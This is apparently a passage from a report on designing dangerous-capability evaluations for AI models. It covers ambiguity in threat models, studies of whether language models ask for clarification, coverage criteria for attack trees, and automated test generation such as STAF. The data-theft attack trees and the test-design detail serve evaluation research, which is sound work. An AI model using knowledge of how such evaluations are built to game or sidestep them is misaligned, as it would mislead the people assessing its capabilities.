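Berry and colleagues think the most effective ways to find ambiguity are perhaps comparing people's readings of a requirement and repeating an interpretation back to its writer. Both take a lot of people's time, so they recommend these methods only where missing an ambiguity would waste at least as much. Evaluations that take months to build, as Zero Energy did, easily qualify. By Berry and colleagues' figures, an error that takes one unit of work to fix in the requirements takes about ten during coding and 200 after release.

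The next remedy is to translate the sentence into something stricter, such as formal logic or a table. For "meaningful help", the three readings become three yes-or-no questions, with eight possible combinations of answers. Each reader marks the combinations that count as meaningful help. Model Y's combination is "no, no, yes", and people who all accepted the original phrase may well disagree about whether that counts. Engineers did something similar with part of the requirements for the International Space Station, expressing an interpretation of them in a tabular notation called SCR.

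Language models can do some of this work. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a system that translates an ambiguous requirement into a formal logic several times, turns each version back into plain language, and has a language model compare them. The system then turns the differences into questions for the user. This is a good use of a model's inconsistency because a person still decides what the requirement means.

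Worked examples and counterexamples come third, and they catch mistakes in the translation. Berry and colleagues recommend writing down test cases and "inverse requirements", which rule out unintended readings. If a vending machine must offer "refreshing drinks", adding that it does not offer tea, coffee or alcohol removes much of the doubt about which drinks count. A threat model could similarly state that getting a novice past an error that had stopped them for a day counts as meaningful help, but that listing five methods, only one of which works, does not.

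Finally, somebody should record the decision, including the readings they rejected and why. Otherwise the next test writer will have to settle the question again and may settle it differently. A default is also useful for ambiguities that nobody has settled yet. Courts in the British legal tradition interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Where a developer has written its own threat model, evaluators could similarly test whichever reading is most likely to reveal a danger. They may have to test more than one reading to find out which that is, as Models X and Y show.

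Some requirements engineers would object to settling everything at the start. Berry and colleagues cite Goguen, who argues that ambiguity can be useful for a while because it avoids prejudging trade-offs that people haven't yet explored. This argument is somewhat persuasive for threat models, since nobody may know yet whether novices get stuck on choosing a method or on carrying it out. Machine-written tests take little effort to produce, so evaluators can generate a separate set for each of the first two readings and report both. Evaluators still need to agree on a reading before they recruit 100 novices.

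### What a silent guess takes away

Building a test exposes gaps in the threat model mainly because the builder gets stuck. Somebody who sets up a network to test "gaining wider access" needs to know which login the attackers start with, how quickly the target company installs updates, whether anyone is monitoring the network, and whether the attackers can try again after triggering an alarm. If the threat model doesn't answer these questions, the builder has to ask the people who wrote it. Their answers improve the threat model even if nobody finishes the test.

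A writer model can fill gaps in a vague threat model with its own assumptions, for example, that the group has an ordinary employee's login and that the company installs updates six months late. The test will run and produce a score, but the threat model will be as vague as before.

People guess silently too, as the pump engineers did. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models in conversation and reports that people rarely ask directly about an unclear phrase, while language models sometimes do.

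### Do language models ask or guess?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent experiment in *AM-Bench*. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

The agents finished 77.0% of tasks with complete instructions, but only 13.8% without the goal. Without the constraints, they finished 77.5%, but only 4.7% of runs respected the missing constraints, partly because the agents hadn't been told about them. More importantly, the agents mostly carried on without asking for clarification. Across the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The limits on an attacker's skill, money and time are also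 constraints, so a writer model may well guess any that are missing without asking.

When a model guesses at a missing detail, the quality of its writing may not reveal the guess. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search for sources and write long reports. On one benchmark, removing all the important details cut the agents' scores by 60–65%. For the two agents whose citations they could check, the citations supported the claims about as well as before. In one case, they removed the mention of surgery from a question about bleeding after tonsil surgery. The answer shifted towards patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

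Those agents usually showed no sign of noticing the gaps. When all the important details were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of runs and the other two agents in 2% or less. Sometimes the agents stated an assumption and went ahead, but those answers lost even more quality in three of the four conditions, perhaps because the agents noticed only the worst gaps. A stated assumption would still be useful when writing tests because a reviewer can reject it.

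Models also have to ask the right question. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks and told six models to ask about any ambiguity they found. The tasks needed about 1.6 questions each on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3. Letting Claude reason at length before replying didn't help. When two details were missing, the best model asked about both in only 8% of tasks. Several models were good at asking about missing units or numerical precision, but when the missing detail was a rule for comparing items, no model asked about it more than 12.5% of the time. The results for the rarer kinds of detail probably rest on a handful of cases. If the pattern holds, a writer model would be more likely to ask whether the budget is in dollars than what "meaningful help" means.

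The newest models ask questions more often, but not much more usefully. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave out some of what they want. On information tasks, where most of the omissions were, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

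The simulated users were also unreliable. They added details that were not in the task in 78% of their answers and contradicted the task in 9%. In one case, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so every run failed. The agent had succeeded on the original request without asking. A writer model's questions should therefore go to the people who wrote the threat model, because another language model answering for them may invent something.

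*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that letting software agents interact with a user about incomplete instructions improved their results by up to 74%. But a model that always asked would be a nuisance. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), between 2.6% and 17.3% of clear tasks, depending on the model, ended with a needless question and no work done.

One fairly easy improvement is to make the search for ambiguity a separate job. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models caught 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the model that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The models asked even less when given background documents, which is a little worrying if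 the model writing the tests will be given a long file on the threat.

The drawback of a separate check is false alarms. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave older models both clear programming requirements and ambiguous versions of them. Only about half of the requirements the models flagged were ambiguous, roughly the same proportion as if they had flagged everything. But threat models are short, so a person has time to read through a list of doubtful phrases.

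*Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a blog post about research at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a system built around this kind of questioning. Its author found that language models "often invent context" when given only a brief description of a system. So one model interviewed the developer, another judged when there was enough information, and a person verified the output. The system found 86% of the threats on a reference list, against 43% for an existing automated tool. The test covered one application, and judging by the percentages, the list seems to have had only seven threats.

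The author now expects better models to make the apparatus unnecessary, because an agent can answer its own questions by reading the code. That seems plausible for threats to software, but less so for "meaningful help to a novice", because somebody has to decide what that means and no code contains the answer.

### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

Evaluators can also look for ambiguity without relying on a model to report it, by giving several models the same text and checking whether the results differ. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this for behaviour specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave.

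Researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They collected responses from twelve models, scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. For five OpenAI models, they then had three language models judge whether each response complied with OpenAI's published specification.

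The judges found a problem with all five models' responses in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, and in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. If five quite different responses all seem to break the rules, the rules most likely conflict or are unclear. Agreement among the judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, about a response to a parent who wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, because they interpreted the specification's requirement of factual accuracy differently. One judge accepted the response because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

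Disagreement between models is a good guide to where to look for ambiguity, but it doesn't prove that the text is at fault. In about 90% of the most disputed cases, at least one response passed. Models can disagree because they were trained differently or because some made a mistake. Yang and colleagues found that, on one set of tasks, programs by different models behaved differently in 30.6% of pairs when the requirement was clear and only slightly more often, in 36.5%, when it was ambiguous. When GPT-4 wrote several programs for the same requirement, the rate doubled from 14.1% to 28.3%. Disagreement among repeated attempts by one capable model may therefore be a clearer sign of ambiguity, although those attempts will share the model's blind spots.

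Agreement among models is even weaker evidence that a text is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this breaks the specification's rule about presenting any point of view, so the models agreed on a case where the specification makes conflicting demands. Several writer models could likewise all assume that a "novice" can program, because they learned from similar text.

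For threat models, the version of this method that takes the least work is to ask several writer models for only the pass condition of each test, repeat the request several times with each model, and have a person read the conditions that differ. This is Davis's test with language models as most of the ten readers. A few readers should still be people who know the field, since spotting the ambiguity in the pump rule required knowing about the waves.

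### A study that found no link

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) found little sign that models write worse tests from ambiguous requirements than from clear ones, an effect we would expect if ambiguity does this much damage. Ma and Eisty took ten real bugs from one Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each. Five language models then wrote oracles from the requirements without seeing the code, and ChatGPT 5.1 rated the ambiguity of each requirement from 1 to 5. The correlations between ambiguity and accuracy ranged from −0.36 to +0.03, and every confidence interval included zero.

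Ten bugs are too few to show much. With ten cases, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.81, a very strong effect, to +0.35. Also, a single model rated each requirement's ambiguity only once, and errors in those ratings would tend to hide a real link. Ma and Eisty call the study a pilot and acknowledge most of these limits.

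Two requirements had the highest ambiguity rating, a 4. All five models wrote perfect oracles for one, about time zones, and did badly on the other, about choosing a type for decimal numbers. Ma and Eisty suspect that what a model has seen in training matters more than how clear the requirement is. A model trained on a lot of code for handling time zones can guess correctly what a vague requirement about them means. "Meaningful help" has no standard meaning to learn, so a model's guess about it is much less likely to be right.

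## Choosing what the tests must cover

Once people have settled what a threat model means, they have to decide how much of it to test. Coverage is the share of required elements that at least one valid test exercises, and the coverage criterion determines which elements are required. These elements might be single steps, complete routes to the goal, or combinations of attacker and target. A test is valid if the model being evaluated can solve it as written, can't solve it without the relevant capability, and has its answer scored correctly. If a threat model has ten required steps with one test each, but two of those tests are broken, coverage is 80%, even though a table of the tests would list one for every step.

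People who write tests by hand often stop when they run out of time or ideas. A writer model can keep producing tests indefinitely, so somebody has to give it a rule for when to stop.

### Four criteria for one attack tree

In the data theft example from the earlier sections, the attacker must get into the network (A), gain wider access by either of two methods (B or C), and take the data out unnoticed (D). This has the form A AND (B OR C) AND D, and four criteria from software testing apply to it fairly directly.

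The simplest approach is to test every step, which takes four tests. For each one, the tester sets up the network as it would be at the start of the step and asks the target model to complete that step. These tests miss the effects of one step on later ones. Suppose method C leaves entries in a log that the security team reads. A target model could pass all four tests, yet an attack that used C would fail because the team would be watching by the time the data left the network.

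Testing every complete route takes only two tests, A-B-D and A-C-D, and could reveal the problem with the log. The tester has to block the other method in each test, or the target model may use the same one twice. A software tester can usually choose inputs that send the program down a particular path, but a target model has to succeed at each step to reach the next. At the success rates used earlier (80% at A and 30% at B), only 24% of runs on the first route would reach D, so a single run probably wouldn't test it. Testers should therefore count a step as covered only if the target model reached it.

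The third criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), comes from aviation software. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994) defines it as requiring that each condition "is shown by execution to independently and correctly affect the outcome". In the example, the conditions are the four steps, and the outcome is whether the whole attack works. Each step can be open (possible on this network) or closed (impossible, perhaps because the tester has removed the flaw it depends on). Trying every combination would take 2⁴ = 16 cases, but five are enough to show that each step matters.

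| Case | A | B | C | D | Attack should | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | open | closed | open | succeed | The reference case |
| 2 | closed | open | closed | open | fail | A matters (compare case 1) |
| 3 | open | closed | closed | open | fail | B matters (compare case 1) |
| 4 | open | closed | open | open | succeed | C matters (compare case 3) |
| 5 | open | open | closed | closed | fail | D matters (compare case 1) |

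NASA's software handbook recommends the same approach for written requirements with several conditions, when running every combination isn't practical.

For AI evaluations, MC/DC mainly checks the threat model and the test environment. The tester would run the five cases with a script, or with a strong model that can already carry out the attack. If the attack succeeds in case 2, the attack tree omits a way into the network. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let models skip a stage. Closing that stage and running the attack again might have exposed the shortcut. The five cases leave out 11 of the 16 combinations, including every one in which B and C are both open, so they would miss an attack that needs part of each method.

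The fourth criterion varies who is attacking and what they want, which the first three do not. It requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one test. Suppose there are three levels of actor, four assets to steal and three kinds of starting access. That gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 full combinations but only 33 pairs of values, and 12 cases can cover all the pairs. Each cell below gives the starting access for one case.

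| Asset | Novice | Programmer | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | No login | Contractor's login | Employee's login |
| Payroll | Contractor's login | Employee's login | No login |
| Source code | Employee's login | No login | Contractor's login |
| Emails | No login | Contractor's login | Employee's login |

No smaller set would work, because there are 12 pairs of actor and asset and each case contains only one of them.

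The 12 cases leave out 24 of the possible combinations, such as a novice with no login who wants the source code. These gaps matter if results often depend on three values at once, which is fairly common in software. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that in one web server, single values caused about 40% of failures and pairs about another 30%, while combinations of three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. A set that covered only pairs could easily have missed nearly a third of the failures. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends covering combinations of four to six values for very strong assurance. It cites several studies in which such sets detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

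Those figures are about software failures, and dangerous capabilities may not follow the same pattern. With only three fields, a writer model can produce all 36 combinations with little extra effort, so there is little reason to stop at pairs. Covering only pairs becomes more useful as the number of fields grows. Five fields with four values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 cases can cover every pair of values.

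The criteria can also be combined. Testing all four steps in each of the 12 settings takes 48 tests, and testing them in all 36 settings takes 144.

All of these numbers depend on how somebody drew the attack tree. Gay, Rajan and colleagues, in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, warn that people can "cheat" MC/DC by restructuring a program. Restructuring a threat model can inflate coverage in the same way. A tester who has tested steps A, B and D but not C has covered three steps out of four. If the tester merges B and C into one step called "gain wider access", coverage rises to 100% without any new tests. There can be good reasons to merge steps, as the section on writing threat models explained, but merging them makes coverage percentages from different threat models hard to compare.

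### Whether coverage predicts detection

Coverage is worth pursuing only if tests with high coverage find more of what they are designed to find. Software researchers have studied for decades whether they do, and their findings conflict.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' tests for five large Java programs, in fixed sizes from three tests to 3,000. For each set, they measured how much of the code it ran, using three increasingly strict criteria, and what share of planted faults it detected.

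Larger test sets tend both to cover more and to detect more, which can make coverage look like a better predictor of detection than it is. Across sets of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and detection, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five programs. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was always lower. In one program it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size, and in another it fell to about zero.

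They also counted only the planted faults in code that a test set had actually run, which measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach. By that measure, coverage and fault detection were generally only weakly correlated among test sets of the same size. The strictest criterion, a close relative of MC/DC, predicted detection no better than checking which lines of code had run. They concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but that high coverage is a bad target. They suggested that the aviation standard, which requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, may add expense without improving quality.

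Six years later, Holmes co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which criticises this method for holding the number of tests fixed. Developers don't set out to write a fixed number of tests or draw them at random. If they write more tests to cover more code, the number of tests is partly a result of pursuing coverage, and holding it fixed removes some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

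Their other main objection is that a strong relationship may produce a low correlation. When the outcome is whether a set of tests detects one particular fault, and 90% of sets do, the correlation can't be much higher than 0.58 even if the underlying link is perfect. This is a serious problem for some later studies of real faults, but less so for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of thousands of planted faults each set detected.

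Chen and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison on 231 real faults. They picked tests at random, kept only those that covered something new, and compared each set with a random set of the same size. The sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the real fault. Once nothing was left to cover, the best way to continue was to add tests that caught planted faults the set had missed.

The two papers differ more on statistics than on what testers should do. Both are compatible with using coverage to decide which test to write next, but neither supports treating 100% coverage as proof that a set of tests is good enough.

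Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied what happens when language models write both the code and the tests. They had five models write Python programs and collected 73,785 faulty ones. They kept only the hardest fault that each model produced on each task, and only if fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered it, which left 6,066 faults. They then selected model-written tests until each set covered as much as the whole pool.

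Depending on the criterion, the sets triggered an average of 32–39% of the faults, meaning that the faulty program behaved differently from a correct one. But they detected only 1–2%, mostly because the tests' expected results were wrong or too weak. These faults were deliberately hard ones, so the rates would be higher for typical faults. A test can exercise the right element without revealing the fault, which is why the definition of coverage has to include the word "valid". The equivalent in a capability evaluation is a grader that marks a working attack as a failure.

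All three studies are about code, so they are at best indirect evidence about AI evaluations. The effect of test set size probably carries over, since a larger set gives the target model more chances to reveal a capability, whatever the set's coverage. If a developer reports 5,000 questions and full coverage, most of the assurance may come from the number of questions.

### Which parts need the most tests

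A coverage percentage counts every element equally, although some matter far more than others. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends concentrating on capabilities that are bottlenecks for an attacker, are the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The paper came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, whose *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* advises starting with such capabilities even if the aim is to cover everything eventually.

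Gekker and colleagues illustrate this with software developers who work at a power plant or similar site and want to attack it from the inside. These developers already know the site, so there is little to gain from testing whether a model can help them research it from outside, though that is a standard part of a cyber attack. They also don't need help with ordinary programming. Their bottleneck is moving between computers inside the network, so that step should get the most tests.

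For an important capability, they want tests to vary in anything that might affect the result, such as the type of software flaw, the setting of the attack and the programming language. Models don't improve evenly, so a set of tests built around one type of flaw could miss a sudden improvement on another.

The tests also need to vary in difficulty. An easy test and a hard test of step D both count as covering D, but only a test near the level described as dangerous in the threat model can show whether the target model has reached it. Gekker and colleagues also recommend including some easier tests so that testers can see a model approaching that level. Difficulty is hard to judge. A common measure is the time the first human team took to solve a challenge, but some cryptography challenges take hours only because a computer has to try a huge number of keys.

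They also raise a question that coverage criteria leave open: how many "similar enough" tasks must a model fail before testers can conclude that it can't do others of the same kind? They don't give a number, but one can be calculated if the tasks are an independent, representative sample of their kind. A model that could solve one in ten such tasks would fail 29 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so 29 straight failures are good evidence that its success rate is below 10%, the threshold Gekker and colleagues use in their example. Similar evidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 straight failures. One test per cell is far too few for either.

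The paper recommends overlapping tests, though the overlap may seem wasteful to a software engineer trying to satisfy a criterion with as few tests as possible. One reason is that each test contains hidden assumptions about how a model will approach the problem. A capable model may fail one test because it tried something the writer hadn't expected, and a second test of the same skill, built differently, can correct the mistake. The advice is based on the authors' experience, and they acknowledge that experiments to validate it would be useful.

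### What existing benchmarks cover

Counting the questions under each heading is an easy way to assess coverage, but it can be very misleading. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) did this for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities that may contribute to large-scale risks. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of them in wide use, by the capabilities each question tested.

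Three of the 13 capabilities had no questions. These were evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. There were five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities.

The capability with the most questions was processing several kinds of data, such as text, images and audio. It had 9,502 questions, or 81% of those that matched any capability. But most of these questions contained only text. For example, a geometry question that described a diagram in words counted as a test of handling images. Prandi and colleagues point out this problem, which shows that a capability can have many matching questions and still be barely tested.

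Broad headings can also hide gaps. The researchers counted 3,396 questions as relevant to CBRN risks, far more than the 17 mentioned earlier, but 1,857 of these were on the tendency to use capabilities harmfully and 1,353 were on lawlessness. The same 1,353 questions also made up most of the 1,595 counted towards cyber risks.

The study is weaker evidence about how developers test for dangerous capabilities. The six benchmarks mostly measure general knowledge, reasoning and social bias, so it isn't surprising that they contain little about weapons. Prandi and colleagues found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used specialised biosecurity questions from SecureBio, which were not among the six benchmarks. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations. Their narrower claim, that the public benchmarks they examined can't on their own demonstrate compliance with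 the code, seems well supported.

The smallest counts are also somewhat uncertain. Gemini's classifications closely matched those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. But if the whole collection contained only 17 CBRN questions, a sample of that size most likely included none, so the match is very weak evidence that Gemini could recognise one.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, started from specialised safety benchmarks instead. They selected 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks and sorted them under four risks from the same code, including CBRN and loss of control. This avoids empty headings, but they say that coverage is still uneven and that experts could reasonably disagree about how the items were sorted.

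A category can also contain several benchmarks and still cover a narrow range of conditions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found nine benchmarks on the safety of several AI agents working together, but all nine ran in closed test environments and gave the agents only restricted tools.

### How near-copies fill a coverage table

Suppose a program prompts a writer model to create one test for each of the 12 cases in the table of actors and assets. For the first case, the writer model creates a company network where an administrator has left a password in a script on a shared drive. For the second, it changes the asset from customer records to payroll files and gives the attacker a contractor's login, but leaves the script where it was. If the other tests reuse the script too, the set will cover all 12 cases and all 33 pairs. But a target model's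 result on every test will depend on whether it searches the shared drive, so the testers will learn no more from all 12 tests than from one.

The writer model followed its instructions, which specified the actor, the asset and the access but didn't require the solutions to differ. If the program makes 12 separate requests, none of them includes the earlier tests, so the model may return the same likely idea each time. If it makes one long request, the later tests follow the pattern of the first. The next section gives duplicate counts from an experiment called STAF, and a later one covers measurements of how similar model-written texts are.

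People reuse templates too, but a team of writers will usually have more than one idea. A writer model can also change the names in a template very easily, so it can fill hundreds of cells in a table before anyone has read the tests.

Near-copies don't provide the overlap that Gekker and colleagues recommend, because they share hidden assumptions and so can't correct each other. They also undermine the calculation about 29 failures. If the results on any two of *n* tests have a correlation of ρ, the *n* tests are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent tests for estimating an average success rate. With a correlation of 0.9, the 12 tests are equivalent to 1.1 independent tests. With a correlation of 0.2, 29 tests are equivalent to about four.

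Filtering by wording removes the most obvious copies. Emmerson and colleagues thinned out their benchmarks using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two items share divided by the number that appear in either. But a writer model can easily describe the same password on a shared drive in completely different words, and this filter would probably keep both versions.

A better coverage criterion would include the method of solution. If the flaw that the attacker must exploit becomes a fourth field with four possible values, there are 144 full combinations, but 16 cases can cover every pair of values. The writer model then can't fill the table with a single trick without mislabeling some cases. Testers should take the value of this field from a working solution, because the writer model's label may be wrong. They can also take the solution to one test, swap the names, and try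 it on the others. If it solves another test, they should count the two as one.

Human labels need the same check. Evaluators have measured hacking skill with challenges from CSAW, a cybersecurity competition, but Gekker and colleagues note that one of those challenges consists of finding a path through a maze.

A coverage table without gaps is likely to persuade people who haven't read the tests. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored their public dashboard of results. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. A published coverage table for machine-written tests should therefore give the number of distinct solutions in each row as well as the number of tests.

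## Generating the tests: rule-based tools and language models

A coverage criterion yields a list of tests to write, such as "get from inside the network to wider access by method B". A person or a program then has to turn each item into a test that runs. Security researchers built tools to do this years before language models could write usable code. Those tools only apply fixed rules, so it is fairly easy to see what they guarantee and what people still have to supply.

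### Paths through a Petri net

Xu, Tu and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Security Test Generation with Formal Threat Models*, derived security tests from threat models written as Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which circles, called places, stand for conditions and boxes, called transitions, stand for actions. A token in a place means that its condition holds. An action can happen only when every place leading into it holds a token. When it happens, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to.

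The data theft example needs four places: "outside the network", "inside", "wider access" and "records copied". One token starts in "outside the network". Breaking in (A) moves it to "inside", either method (B or C) moves it to "wider access", and taking the data out (D) moves it to "records copied". A program can try every action possible at the start, then every action possible after that, and so on. It will find two complete attacks, A-B-D and A-C-D, the same two it would find from an attack tree.

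A Petri net can also record side effects. Suppose again that method C leaves entries in a log that the security team reads. An engineer adds a place called "team on alert", makes C put a token there, and draws a special arrow that blocks D while the token is present. The program now finds only A-B-D. The attack tree would still show A-C-D as a working route.

A computer can't execute a step like "break in", so a path such as A-B-D isn't yet a test. *An Advanced Approach for Choosing Security Patterns and Checking their Implementation* (Salva and Regainia, 2020) explains how Xu's method turns paths into executable tests. The engineer writes a mapping that links each place and transition to a block of code, and the program uses it to convert each path. The mapping does the same job as the adaptor in the bank card example.

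Xu and colleagues tried the method on the web shop Magento and the file server FileZilla. They built the threat models by considering how each system's functions could be exposed to the six kinds of threat in STRIDE, a standard checklist that includes faking an identity, tampering with data and gaining extra privileges. The tests found multiple security risks in each system, and the tool could generate and run the code for most of the tests automatically. The researchers then made faulty versions of the systems by planting common kinds of vulnerability, and the tests detected most of these versions.

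A related method did much better on a different kind of specification, the rules about who may do what in a system. In *A Model-Based Approach to Automated Testing of Access Control Policies*, Xu, Thomas and colleagues' tests detected 99.7% of the planted faults, and the remaining faults didn't break any rule.

The difference probably arises partly because a program can check whether a set of access rules is complete. In one example, a library's rules allowed borrowing on working days and forbade it on holidays, but left out maintenance days. The specification listed all three kinds of day, so a program could find the gap. The method then recorded the missing case as "undefined" instead of guessing. Nobody can list every kind of attack, so a program can't find the gaps in a threat model the same way.

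Rule-based generation guarantees that each test follows from the threat model, because each test is one path through the net and a person drew every transition in it. The same net and selection rule also produce the same tests each time. *An Automated Test Generation Technique for Software Quality Assurance* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) describes a fuller version of the tool that lets testers choose the coverage criterion.

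People have to supply the net and the code for every step. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which the difficulty of building good models was a major barrier to this kind of testing. If an engineer maps a step to the wrong code, every test that uses the step will contain the same error.

In AI evaluations, there is another difficulty: the model being tested has to carry out the attack. Xu's scripts carry it out themselves because they test the web shop. A generated script therefore can't be the test, but it can serve as a reference solution, since a script that succeeds proves that the item can be solved. Somebody also has to build a shop with the right flaw, whereas Xu used Magento, which already existed.

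### Attack patterns chosen by a threat model

*Integrating Threat Modeling and Automated Test Case Generation into Industrialized Software Security Testing* (Marksteiner, Ramler and Sochor, 2019) starts from a data-flow diagram, which many engineers already draw. The diagram shows the parts of a system and the data that passes between them. A threat template lists what can go wrong with each kind of part or connection. The threats come from a library, and people assess their risks by hand before a program matches the template to the diagram and lists the threats specific to that system. For example, if the template says that attackers may alter messages on an untrusted network, the program lists that threat for every connection that crosses one.

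The test generator works from a list of ordinary commands, such as the messages a device can send. Engineers code attacks, such as flooding the device with messages, as extra commands. The generator uses an attack only if the threat model specifies the matching vulnerability. It builds each test one command at a time, running each command on the device and checking the response before adding it to the sequence. The finished test is usually a long stretch of valid traffic with attacks mixed in, which can reach internal states that an attack on a freshly started device wouldn't.

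This approach guarantees less than the Petri nets do. The threat model determines which attacks appear, but a random or search-based method chooses their order. To confirm that the approach was feasible, Marksteiner and colleagues built a demonstrator for data hubs that use MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices. They didn't report how many faults it found.

They acknowledged that the templates left out details the generator needs to set up a test environment, such as the operating system and network settings. They also wrote that engineers still had to code an attack for each threat, and described this as "significant engineering work".

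Salva and Regainia found that some other tools generated abstract tests that couldn't run, while others helped people write working tests but needed very detailed threat models. Their own tool generates a test stub for each attack step, which a developer then completes. Each stub has a "given" section that puts the application into a known state, a "when" section that acts on it, and a "then" section that checks the result. In an attack tree, a step's starting and finishing conditions could fill the "given" and "then" sections.

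### STAF, step by step

*STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn attack trees into code for testing car security. The case study is a battery management system, and its attack tree covers an attacker who intercepts and alters the car's diagnostic messages.

STAF receives the attack tree as a structured file. A language model extracts the individual threats from it, along with details such as the access an attacker needs. STAF then searches a database of car security documents, including scripts from an existing test platform and a public catalogue of attacks on vehicles, and retrieves the ten best matches. The language model marks each one as relevant or not. If fewer than three are relevant, STAF searches the web as well.

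The model then writes the tests from the threats and the documents. Each test has a name, the threat it addresses, setup and cleanup instructions, Python code, and an expected result. Given a reviewing prompt, a language model scores the tests from 0 to 100 on alignment with the attack tree, completeness and runnability, lists missing threats, and suggests improvements. The model that wrote the tests then revises them and adds new ones. The review and revision repeat until every score is above 90, or for at most four rounds.

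Khule and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 alone, with STAF, and with STAF plus a protocol model. The protocol model is a diagram of how a device responds to each message in each state. The researchers inferred it automatically from observed behaviour. The quality scores below are out of 10.

| Condition | Tests | Distinct tests | Alignment | Runnability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
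| GPT-4.1 alone | 9 | 9 | 7.00 | 9.00 | 5.50 |
| GPT-4.1 with STAF | 60 | 22 | 9.80 | 9.00 | 8.50 |
| GPT-4.1 with STAF and protocol model | 65 | 27 | 9.00 | 9.67 | 7.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 5 | 5 | 6.50 | 4.17 | 4.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with STAF | 21 | 18 | 8.83 | 0.00 | 7.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with STAF and protocol model | 30 | 14 | 9.33 | 0.00 | 9.00 |

With STAF, GPT-4.1 wrote more than twice as many distinct tests as it did alone. But 38 of the 60 tests it wrote with STAF were redundant, so counting all 60 would greatly overstate the gain. Neither model wrote redundant tests alone, so the redundancy probably comes from STAF's review loop, which prompts the model for new tests in each round.

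The quality scores are weaker evidence because they cover only three scripts per condition. GPT-4.1's rise in runnability from 9.00 to 9.67 is a gain of two points out of a possible 30 across the three scripts. It is also unclear who did the scoring, since the paper describes it as manual in one place and refers to an "LLM evaluator" in another. Khule and colleagues write that protocol models improved alignment and completeness, but both scores fell for GPT-4.1.

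The protocol model did change the content of the tests. GPT-4.1 alone tested the car's error handling by sending a message that was too short. With the protocol model, it tried undocumented functions and long messages split into parts, and it switched between diagnostic sessions, which it hadn't done before. More code doesn't always mean a better test, though. One of the published scripts has a faulty rule for deciding whether the car passed, which the next section explains.

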